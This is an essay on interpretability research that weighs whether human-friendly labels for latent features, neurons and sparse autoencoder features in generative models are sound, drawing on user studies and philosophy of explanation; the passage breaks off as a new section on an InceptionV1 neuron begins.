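# Whether human-understandable labels for latent features are a sound goal for explaining neural generative models

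## Latent features and how they are labelled

A generative model is a neural network that has learned from a large collection of text, images or other data to produce new data of the same kind. To do this, it computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, most of which have no obvious meaning. Researchers who want to explain the model pick out some of these numbers, called latent features, and give each one a short label in ordinary language. They may label one feature "smile" in a model that draws faces, or "legal language" in a model that writes text.

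### Where the latent features lie

*Comparing the latent space of generative models* (Asperti and Tonelli, 2022) describes generative modelling as the task of learning a probability distribution from samples of it. The models it compares do this using a short list of numbers, *z*, in which each number is a latent dimension. To make a new image, the program draws *z* at random from a simple known distribution, normally a bell curve for each number, and a neural network turns *z* into an image. The paper's face models have between 64 and 512 latent dimensions. StyleGAN, which has 512, produces images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The hope behind this compression is that a fairly small number of factors explains most of the variation in real data, and that the latent dimensions will match those factors.

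Two families of model work this way. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a *z*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that *z*. Training reduces the sum of the error in the rebuilt image and a term that pulls the encoded values towards the bell curve. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which makes images from random *z*, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The two are trained in alternation, ideally until the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. A GAN has no encoder, so finding the *z* for an existing photograph requires searching for it or training another network to find it.

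Diffusion models and language models have no such compact list, so researchers look at the inner layers of the network. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it over many steps until a picture is left. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that combines its inputs into one number, its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, and a direction in the space of these vectors is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions. The term "latent feature" covers latent dimensions, neurons and directions.

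### Why single neurons are hard to name

Much early work labelled individual neurons, which look like the obvious choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) connects this habit with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the individual neuron to be the working unit of the nervous system. Labelling neurons proved difficult because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that, to an observer, seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A common example from image models is a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

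The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, but the network would benefit from several thousand distinct pieces of information about a text, only a few of which apply at any moment. It can then give each piece its own combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap. The overlap causes little interference between pieces that rarely apply together. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to several non-English languages, and they note that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because they are almost mutually exclusive.

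Lack of room is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, which is higher the less probability it gives the right token, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Responding to two kinds of input therefore gives the lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. After this and some failed experiments, the researchers stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each respond to one kind of input, and looked for better units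 inside ordinary models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The tool they chose was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Their subject was a language model with a single layer of the relevant kind, 512 neurons wide, so that each token yields a vector *x* of 512 activations. The SAE's encoder subtracts a fixed offset from *x*, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and sets every negative number to zero. In the version they studied most, this gives a list *f*(*x*) of 4,096 numbers, and for any one token nearly all of them are zero. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for each of the 4,096 units. It multiplies each direction by its unit's number and adds everything up, offset included, to get *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training on about 8 billion activation vectors adjusts encoder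 and decoder together so as to lower the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_1\Big)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the units' activations multiplied by λ, a constant that the researcher chooses. Every active unit therefore adds to the loss, which favours reconstructions that use few units. Without the second term, there would be no basis for choosing among the infinitely many ways to write a vector of 512 numbers as a weighted sum of 4,096 directions.

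Later designs change how the SAE limits the number of active units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the penalty above is meant only to reduce the number of active units but also shrinks the activations of those that remain. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of units for each input, BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a unit counts as off. All these designs have the same aim. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the SAE has recovered some particular structure is a separate question.

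The formula has no term for readability, and the labels are added from outside after training. An SAE could reach a very low loss with 4,096 units that nobody can interpret, just as a VAE can reconstruct faces well without any dimension that a person would call "smile". Researchers include sparsity partly because they hope sparse units will also be readable, but Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this holds under strong optimisation.

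Readability still influences which SAEs people keep. Bricken and colleagues tried to tell good SAEs from bad ones with a measure based on total information, but it generally failed to track how interpretable the features seemed to them. They instead used several signals together, and the first they listed was whether the features made sense on inspection.

Their SAE did well by that human standard. One member of the team scored 162 SAE features and neurons at various levels of activation, without knowing which were which. The score, on a scale that runs to 14, covered how confident he was in his interpretation and how well the examples fitted it. The median was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he could not form any hypothesis. One rater from the team is weak evidence, but the gap is very wide. Of the SAE's 4,096 features, 168 could not be labelled because they were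 active on none of 100 million examples, and the team set aside another 292 that were active less than once in a million and behaved oddly in other ways.

### Labelling by changing the output

Latent traversal is the standard way to find a name for a latent feature in a VAE or a GAN. The labeller gets a starting *z* for a face, by encoding a photograph or drawing *z* at random, then changes one dimension in small steps while keeping the others fixed. The decoder or generator turns each altered *z* into an image, and the labeller lays the images out in a row and writes down what changes. *L-VAE* (2025) applies this procedure to CelebA, a collection of about 202,000 photographs of celebrities, and reports a dimension along which people grow older.

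To label a dimension, a labeller might encode a photograph of a woman with a neutral expression and set that dimension to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn, the range used in *Gated Variational AutoEncoders* (2019). Her mouth might be level and closed at −2, with its corners rising as the value increases and her teeth showing at 2, while her hair, the angle of her head and the background stay the same. If a few more faces change in the same way, the labeller calls the dimension "smile". *IB-GAN* (2025) names six dimensions of a face model from rows of images like these: smile, azimuth (how far the head turns to the side), skin tone, gender, hair length and hair colour.

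Real rows are often less tidy. When the IB-GAN researchers trained their model on simple drawn shapes, five of its ten dimensions controlled rotation, shape, size and the two coordinates of position, and the other five changed nothing visible. Other dimensions change more than one feature. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (2020) reports that in InfoGAN, an earlier GAN, one unit changes both the smile and the elevation of the head, and that in a VAE called FactorVAE, skin texture changes somewhat along with the smile. A labeller who watched only the mouth would still label both "smile".

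The labeller also chooses how far to vary a feature's value. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) varies it by at most 1 either side of the encoder's value. The conventional range is −3 to 3, but *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) found that some dimensions had values outside that range, and instead used one and a half times the lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images. A narrow range may well miss a second change that a wider one would reveal.

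The final judgement is still made by eye. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (2026) compares face traversals from two models side by side to see which model better separates background colour from skin tone. It also reports FID, which measures how closely generated images as a group resemble real ones, not whether a label fits.

Some work instead chooses the label first and then looks for a direction in the latent space that matches it. Asperti and Tonelli describe InterFaceGAN, which assumes that a flat boundary divides the latent space for a given attribute, with smiling faces on one side, for example, and unsmiling ones on the other. A standard classification algorithm finds the boundary, and moving *z* at right angles to it makes the face smile more or less.

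### Labelling by the strongest examples

With language models, people usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. They run a large body of text through the model, record how active the feature is at each token, and sort the passages by activation. They then read the passages at the top of the list, called the top-activating examples, and write down what they have in common.

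People cannot read through examples for every feature in a model with a great many of them, so researchers gave the task to language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), they showed GPT-4 contexts in which a given neuron was active and asked for a short explanation of the pattern. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the format as a list with one token and its activation on each line. The team labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, but OpenAI acknowledged, in a post with the same title as the paper, that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly when GPT-4 used them to predict the neurons' activity. Later work kept the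 method but mostly applied it to SAE features instead of neurons, and the cost fell. EleutherAI put the cost of labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at 1,300 dollars with one labelling model and 8,500 dollars with another, compared with roughly 200,000 dollars for earlier methods.

Many polysemantic neurons appear to represent one thing when one reads only their top examples, but examples with weaker activation show the mixture. Bricken and colleagues therefore changed the input to their labeller, Claude 2. For each feature, it received 49 examples: ten from the strongest band of activation, two from each of twelve other bands, five at random, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appear in other contexts. It also received the next tokens that the feature makes most and least likely, and eight worked demonstrations written by people. The researchers instructed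 it to answer succinctly without listing particular tokens.

The label "legal language" shows what each part is for. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language account of this work, lists it among the features found in the 512-neuron layer, along with DNA sequences, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Suppose the ten strongest passages for a feature come from contracts, court rulings and terms of service, and the activation peaks on words such as "party" and "hereby". The weaker bands contain newspaper reports of trials, and the random passages barely activate the feature. The passages with familiar tokens in other contexts include one about a birthday party, which does not activate it, so the word "party" alone is not enough. The feature also makes "thereof" and "pursuant" more likely as next tokens. Based on this evidence, the labeller names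 the feature "legal language".

Features can be much narrower than a label such as "legal language" suggests. In one of their larger SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a chain of features that together follow a single stock phrase, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", from the file headers used with popular open-source software licences. "Legal language" would be true of each feature but would miss most of what is particular about it.

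Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis about the feature, and they consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. A traversal shows how the output changes when a dimension changes, whereas top-activating examples show what in the input accompanies the feature's activity. On their own, these examples don't show how the model uses the feature. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer a description to cover both what activates a feature and how it affects the output. Giving Claude 2 lists of the tokens that a feature made more likely was a step in that direction.

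### The question and the two positions

In both procedures, a person or a language model looks at a limited selection of material after training and chooses words to describe it.

On one view, the labels are partly subjective, but this is not a flaw, because the purpose of explaining a model is to help people understand it, and a label therefore has to suit the way its users think.

Others argue that labels for latent features can be unreliable, and can reflect what the labeller expected to find more than what the model computes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a reader's interpretation of top-activating examples depends on prior beliefs, and that the reader may project human concepts onto a model that works with unfamiliar ones.

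## The argument that labels should suit human understanding

People who see no harm in partly subjective labels can defend their view with an argument in four premises:

1. An explanation is for someone, so how good it is depends partly on who receives it.
2. People understand new things through concepts they already have.
3. A simplification can give people real understanding even if it is not strictly true.
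4. Labels that follow these principles let people predict what a model will do, or control it.

On this argument, a label can depend on the observer without being defective. A lawyer might call a feature "warranty disclaimers" and a programmer call the same feature "licence boilerplate". Neither is wrong if each can work with the name they chose.

The argument depends largely on the claim about prediction and control, because a label can be familiar and simple but still useless. The other premises come from writers who were mostly discussing different kinds of models, such as classifiers, which sort inputs into categories (for example, loan applications into approvals and refusals). Their reasoning does not always apply to latent features.

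### An explanation is for someone

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to present something to a human in understandable terms. They think people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. Sorting post by postcode needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the machines work. But designers may train a clinical system to lower patients' cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. An explanation can reveal that omission, but only if the doctor reading it can understand it.

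Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to test explanations on people. They think the best evidence comes from experts who use an explanation in their real work, and the next best from lay people who do a simpler version of the task. They also think measures that involve no people, such as how sparse a model is, work best once human experiments have validated them. Researchers who hope sparsity will make SAE features readable are relying on such a measure.

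Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reaches the same premise by contrasting AI users with science students. A physics student can become a physicist and master the best explanations in the field. A doctor or a parole officer who uses a model has no reason to become a computer scientist, so they can't use an explanation that only a computer scientist can follow. Páez agrees with Miller and colleagues that many AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users.

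An older tradition in the philosophy of science rejects the premise. For Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon, an explanation has to be true, and whether it gives anyone a sense of understanding is a matter for psychologists. On this view, a label that suits its reader is easier to communicate but no better as an explanation. Páez criticises theories at the opposite extreme, which make explanation purely a matter of context, because he thinks they leave it without any objectivity.

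A modest form of the premise holds. The audience can determine which words to use, how much detail to give and how long the explanation should take to read, but not what the feature does. Doshi-Velez and Kim's own reasons for wanting explanations support this limit. If an auditor wants to know whether a loan model discriminates in some way that its designers never thought of, a label that matches the auditor's expectations may be worse than no label.

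*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a user study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, found that explanations exposing the model's internals risk seeming opaque or arbitrary to users. It also found that users consider explanations in the style people use with each other helpful and persuasive, but that these may be only loosely connected to what the model did.

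### People understand through the concepts they have

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A chunk may be a raw input, such as the brightness of a pixel, or something that already has meaning for the reader, such as "chair" for a collection of pixels or "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. People's chunks depend on their expertise. A clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, where a layperson might see no connection.

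Labels for latent features are chunks in this sense. "Smile" stands for a coordinated change in thousands of pixels. "Azimuth", one of the labels in the IB-GAN work, is as good a chunk for an engineer but a poor one for anyone who doesn't know the word.

Doshi-Velez and Kim present these ideas as hypotheses to test in experiments. When Páez looked for such experiments two years later, he found very few. In one, decision tables helped people with credit-scoring problems more than decision trees or lists of rules did, but all 51 participants were graduate business students and the tables, trees and rules were extremely simple. Páez thought the result was of limited use. He also noted that none of the methods in a large survey of the field came with a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation.

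People can also acquire concepts, so the premise is less restrictive than it looks. Páez describes a student who learns the rules of logic from a textbook. At first she can apply them only to cases like those in the book, but her grasp of the rules gradually stops depending on those cases. He also describes an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, which may show better than any verbal statement why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Someone who has watched one may understand the motion without being able to put it into words. If understanding can grow in these ways, a labeller who uses only the reader's existing vocabulary may limit what the reader learns, and the difficulty is greater for features that match no human concept.

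A defender of the premise can reply that readers need a starting point. They can begin with "legal language" and narrow it to "the warranty paragraph in software licences" once they see which legal texts leave the feature inactive. This is reasonable, but it works only if readers see the cases where the label fails, which the label alone does not provide.

### When a simplification is harmless

Philosophers call a mental state factive if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that the earth is flat. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is factive. Páez describes a moderate position, which requires only the central claims behind a person's understanding to be true, and a more radical one, which does not require any of them to be true. He draws on Catherine Elgin, who calls the idealisations of science "felicitous falsehoods", and cites Angela Potochnik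 on the role of models and idealisations in science.

An underground map, for example, shows the tunnels in the wrong places and changes the distances between stations, but it has to show the lines, stations and interchanges correctly. In a passage that Páez quotes, Elgin says that a model may be "true enough" because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or because it fails only in cases that its users do not care about. Whether a model is true enough can therefore depend on what it is used for.

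Páez goes further and argues that true explanations of an opaque model's decisions are impossible in principle, because training involves randomness and the model's internal states consist of millions of interdependent values. This seems too strong. Randomness in training does not stop anyone from tracing what the finished network computes, and researchers have since traced a few such computations in language models. The argument for human-friendly labels requires only that some simplifications do no harm and that people can tell which ones.

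Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a way to tell. She starts from the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas by *PV* = *nRT*, where *R* is a constant. The law treats the particles of the gas as if they never interacted, which is false. Physicists can correct it with the virial equation, in which $V_m$ is the volume per mole and the coefficients *B*, *C* and so on reflect interactions between particles:

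$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V_m} + \frac{C}{V_m^2} + \dots$$

At low pressure, $V_m$ is large and the terms after the 1 are close to zero, so leaving out the interactions barely affects the result. Sullivan thinks the omission is an improvement, because it shows that the interactions make no difference in these conditions. At high pressure they matter, and physicists use other laws.

She compares this with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and RIVM later had to remove the simplification. Both models contain falsehoods, but Sullivan applies the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory that a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result.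 RIVM's simplification did not meet that standard, because the distance nitrogen travelled greatly affected how much of the pollution each source was responsible for.

According to Sullivan, Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that some methods of explaining classifiers are successful idealisations because they simplify, pick out what made a difference and concentrate on one causal pattern. One of them, LIME, approximates a model's behaviour around a single input with a simple linear formula and lists the properties of the input that mattered most. Sullivan herself finds that leading methods often fail as idealisations. She also mentions accuracy tests in which the best method reached only about 85 per cent agreement with the model it was supposed to explain. On her approach, that figure is not decisive by itself, because the errors may or may not involve things that affected the decision.

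The same test works for labels. FactorVAE, one of the face models in the previous section, has a dimension that changes the smile and, to some extent, the texture of the skin. An illustrator who wants a happier face can call it "smile" and ignore the skin, but someone generating faces to test a skin-analysis program cannot ignore the change in texture. Which omissions matter depends on the user's purpose, as the argument for human-friendly labels implies. But applying the test requires knowing a fact about the model, namely what else the dimension changes.

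Sullivan also defines idealisations as intentional distortions, and many labels do not meet this condition. A physicist who uses the gas law ignores the interactions between particles, but knows that these interactions exist and roughly when they will make the law inaccurate. A labeller who writes "legal language" after reading a few dozen examples usually does not know what else activates the feature. The label may be a good guess, but the success of the gas law is no reason to trust it.

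Páez would probably accept much of this. He wants simplified explanations to be as faithful to the original model as possible and completely open about their limits, and he warns that explanations shaped by users' preferences tend to be oversimplified and biased. His account supports fitting a label to its reader only if the reader also learns where the label stops working.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

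Páez describes a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about how they do it. He cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. On Páez's account, he knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why, because understanding includes being able to answer such "what if" questions. Someone who reads that a dimension means "smile" may be in a similar position. They know what the word means, but they cannot tell from it how changing the dimension will affect a face in profile, or one that is already smiling.

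People often think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". Masters, Gallagher and colleagues write that people also tend to trust explanations too much and rely too heavily on systems that seem transparent. In a user study, they show that this leaves people open to deceptive explanations that follow the recommended practice for explainable AI. Such deception can be unintentional, and Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some of it to the interaction of technical limits, cognitive biases and the priorities of organisations.

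Short, familiar labels may be especially likely to produce this false confidence, because a word like "smile" gives readers no obvious reason to check whether it fits the feature. If so, the qualities that make a label suit its readers also make its failures harder to notice. Defenders of such labels therefore cannot rely on users' reports that the labels make sense to them.

The remedy is to measure what people can do with an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several possible tests. In one, people choose the better of two explanations, which mostly measures what they like. In another, they predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. In a third, they also see the output and say how to change the input to get a different output. A person who only feels that they understand should do badly at prediction.

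### Whether people can predict and control the model

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, directly tested how well people could control a model's output. Each participant saw two images from the same model and tried to make the first match the second, the target, by moving sliders, one for each latent dimension. The first image changed immediately as a slider moved. The program showed how closely the two agreed, and counted the target as complete at 90 per cent agreement, or 75 per cent for handwritten digits. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds, or 45 seconds for the digits.

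The researchers used three collections of data. One contained simple shapes that vary in five ways: shape, size, rotation and the two coordinates of position. Another contained curves that add a straight line to a sine wave,

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5),$$

so that five numbers fix the slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. The last was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the shapes and curves, the researchers could build a reference model whose latent dimensions were exactly the five quantities behind the data. Handwriting has no such list, so for the digits they used a "semi-supervised" model, which they trained to keep the identity of the digit in a dimension of its own. They compared these models with a VAE and with an ordinary autoencoder, which lacks the VAE's pull towards a bell curve and which researchers generally expect to have unreadable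 dimensions.

Fifteen people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, took part in each condition. On average, they completed these shares of the targets:

| Data | Ordinary autoencoder | VAE | Reference or semi-supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | 38% | 40% | 73% |

The differences are large. For the digits, the gap in completion between the autoencoder and the semi-supervised model had a p-value of 0.0006, above the threshold of 0.00011 that the researchers set to allow for their 435 statistical tests. A measure of error over time did meet the threshold. The researchers also excluded anyone who completed none of the seven digit targets. This removed more than half of the people who tried a ten-dimensional autoencoder, so it probably made the hardest models look easier than they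 were.

Ten students also worked with the digit models while thinking aloud, and could type a label next to each slider. All of them found the semi-supervised model easier to comprehend than the autoencoder. They moved a slider the right way at once if they knew what it did, and otherwise nudged sliders and watched whether the agreement figure rose. One student found this nudging so mindless that they could have held a conversation at the same time. Only about 20 per cent of the students who used five-dimensional models could label any given dimension of the autoencoder. The students labelled the digit dimension of the semi-supervised model "number", "digit" or "class", but agreed much less about some of its other dimensions. One student felt they understood physically what certain dimensions were doing but had no agreed word for it, much like Páez's observer of the orrery.

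Ross and colleagues consider the objection that these students had only an illusion of explanatory depth. They reply that an illusion would not explain why participants felt the same way about the same models, wrote similar labels and improved most consistently on the models they said they understood. The agreement in feelings is not very convincing, since people can share an illusion. The improvement is better evidence.

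People do not seem to do better with the easier models just because those models produce a smaller range of images, which would let people reach the target by luck. The semi-supervised digit model could reproduce a wider range of images than another VAE variant in the study, and people still did better with it.

A second task shows how easily an experiment can fail to measure understanding. Other participants saw sample images with one dimension set low, medium or high, and had to decide which setting a new image had. With the curves, people who saw samples sorted into three groups answered correctly 81 per cent of the time for the ordinary autoencoder and 65 per cent for the reference model, the reverse of what would be expected if the task measured understanding. Participants who thought aloud said they had matched the pictures by eye without trying to work out what the dimension meant.

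The slider experiment is good evidence that people can control a generative model better when its dimensions match concepts they have. It is weaker evidence for the premise about labels, because the researchers gave participants no labels and compared different models rather than different labels for one model. The semi-supervised model did well partly because the researchers had built a human concept into its training, which is different from describing an existing model in human terms. The models also had at most ten dimensions, while SAEs have thousands of features or more. Ross and colleagues suspect that even a hundred dimensions might be inherently uninterpretable unless people could consider a few at a time.

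An experiment on a different kind of explanation gave the opposite result. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that an image classifier had misclassified, and the correct category for each. The workers had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options, four drawn at random from the other categories. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the classifier most.

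The maps made people worse at the task. In the more tightly controlled experiment, two separate groups of workers judged the same 200 photographs. Those who saw the maps were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who did not. An earlier experiment used different photographs in each condition, and many workers took part in both conditions. Workers in that experiment were right 73 per cent of the time with the maps and 81 per cent without them.

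The maps' effect on accuracy varied with the type of error the classifier had made. When the classifier had confused two things that look alike, accuracy in the controlled experiment fell from 84 per cent without the maps to 66 per cent with them. When it seemed to have relied on the background, as when it detected a shower curtain in a bathroom that had none, accuracy fell from 59 to 41 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly when the classifier had relied on only part of an object or had labelled another object in the picture, but these rises were not statistically significant.

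Shen and Huang's study cannot refute the premise about labels because it examined neither labels nor a generative model. They also showed workers all the maps together, and a single good map might have worked better. Because the wrong options were random, workers may often have found the answer just by asking what else the object looked like, and the maps may have distracted them from that. Still, the developers of saliency maps had ordinary users in mind, and the maps made those users worse at predicting the classifier's output. A defender of human-friendly labels needs evidence from similar tasks that use the labels themselves as the explanation.

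### Learning about the data, learning about the model and steering the output

The word "understanding" covers at least three aims in this debate. A researcher may want to learn about the data, to learn about the model, or to steer what the model produces. A label's dependence on the observer matters much more for some of these aims than for others.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of learning about data. It argues that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. A concept is unknown in this sense if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to a question. The concept itself can be ordinary. For example, researchers may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

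Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding what in a large collection of texts predicts an outcome, such as how much engagement a headline attracts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its steps. An SAE turns each text's embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, into a short list of active features. A statistical procedure then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected feature with texts that do not activate it, and describes the difference. If the description is "protests or actions of dissent", the hypothesis is that headlines about protest get more, or less, engagement.

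Researchers no longer need the feature after that. They can have a language model mark which headlines are about protest and check whether those headlines attract more engagement. This check shows whether the pattern holds, and if it does, the researchers have learned something true about headlines even if the label described the feature badly. Peng and colleagues make this point, and it is the best argument for labels that suit human understanding. The label has to be a clear concept that people can look for in new texts, but it hardly matters whether someone else would have named the feature differently.

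Peng and colleagues report that Movva's method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included topic models and prompting a language model. They also report that raters found its hypotheses more helpful. An illusion of understanding could distort the raters' opinions, but it is less likely to affect the statistical result.

Other researchers have put SAEs to similar uses. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for differences between language models' answers, and one of its hypotheses is that Grok-4 explicitly asks the user for more context. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds verbal cues that distinguish machine-written text and builds strong classifiers from them. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates many such hypotheses and tests them statistically. All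 this work studies bodies of text, even when a language model wrote them.

Learning about the model is more demanding. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws this contrast between its own tool, SAEfarer, and Movva's method. SAEfarer relates SAE features to a classifier's predictions and errors, so a wrong label would mislead its users about the classifier.

Peng and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues that shows how much can depend on the exact label. A language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". As soon as it had finished the first line, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and confirmed it by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues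 point out that a feature active for all animals would have made it hard to tell planning from improvising. "Animals" would be a familiar word and a natural simplification of "rabbit", but it would have hidden whether the model had planned the rhyme.

Peng and colleagues group this study with the work on headlines because both involve discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. But the two are quite different when it comes to whether labels may depend on the observer. A researcher can test a hypothesis about headlines on the headlines themselves, without returning to the feature. A hypothesis about how a model plans a rhyme has to be right about the model's own features, and a reader's satisfaction with the label is not evidence that it is.

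Steering means changing a feature to produce a particular kind of output. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in a chatbot, which then brought up the bridge in its answers. Steering with SAE features has done less well in systematic comparisons. Peng and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, found the SAE feature that best predicted each one, and increased it while the model answered a question. Telling the model to include the concept worked better, as did further training on examples. Peng and colleagues note that later work has produced more positive results.

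Wu and colleagues chose features by how well they predicted a concept, so their result does not directly measure the quality of labels. It does suggest that a feature can predict a concept well and still be poor at producing it. Someone who chooses which features to steer by their labels runs the same risk if the labels are based only on examples that activate the features. They can see the output and try another feature if it is wrong, but getting the right output would not prove that they understood the feature they used. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, people completed a third of the curve targets with the ordinary autoencoder, even though its dimensions made very little sense to them.

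## Why several labels can fit one feature

A labeller sees a few dozen examples of a feature's activity, but the label has to hold for every input the model might receive. Faces that suggest the label "smile" may fit "visible teeth" or "posing for a photograph" just as well. To choose among these labels, the labeller would need different faces, such as one smiling with a closed mouth or one shouting.

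### How much the examples leave open

We can treat a label as a rule that sorts every possible input into "active" and "inactive". If a model can receive *n* different inputs and the labeller has seen the feature's activity on *k* of them, then $2^{n-k}$ rules fit those *k* observations. With only 100 possible inputs and 50 examples, that is more than a million billion rules. Nearly all are arbitrary lists that nobody would propose, but a few sensible ones usually remain.

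Activating examples alone cannot rule out a broader label. Passages from contracts fit "legal language", but they also fit "formal English" and "text". Bricken and colleagues gave their labeller random passages, which help because they can show where the feature is inactive.

The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated this difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960) with a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a native speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Seeing more rabbits doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one and at a stage of its life. Quine concluded that nothing the speaker did could settle the translation.

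Rival labels for a feature are usually easier to separate than Quine's rival translations. "Smile" and "visible teeth" may both fit every face the labeller saw, but only "smile" fits a closed-mouth smile, so testing the feature on such an image can show which label is right. If two labels fit exactly the same inputs, as "warranty disclaimers" and "licence boilerplate" might, the labeller can safely choose the one that suits the reader. But a labeller who chooses "smile" over "visible teeth" because it is the more natural word may be wrong about the model.

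Philosophers of mind face a related difficulty, the disjunction problem, when they ask what makes a mental state about one thing and not another. On a simple causal theory, a state means whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor pointed out in the 1980s that a cow on a dark night can put someone in the state that horses normally cause. The theory then implies that the state means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out any error of this kind, because whatever causes the state becomes part of its meaning.

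Several labels could fit a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. It might represent cats, in which case its response to cars is an error. It might represent "cat or car front", in which case neither response is an error. Or it might respond to something the two share, in which case neither "cat" nor "car" belongs in the label.

Fodor's solution was that cows produce the "horse" state only because horses do, whereas horses would produce it even if cows did not. Other philosophers ask what the state evolved to do, but this does not settle every case. For example, a frog snaps at flies and also at small dark pellets. If nearly all the small dark moving things around frogs were flies, natural selection would have favoured the same detector whether we call its target "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Similarly, if two properties nearly always occur together in a neural network's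 training data, a neuron that detects either one may serve the network about equally well.

### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 now has two very different labels. InceptionV1 is an image classifier, not a generative model, but researchers label its neurons much as they label those of a language model.

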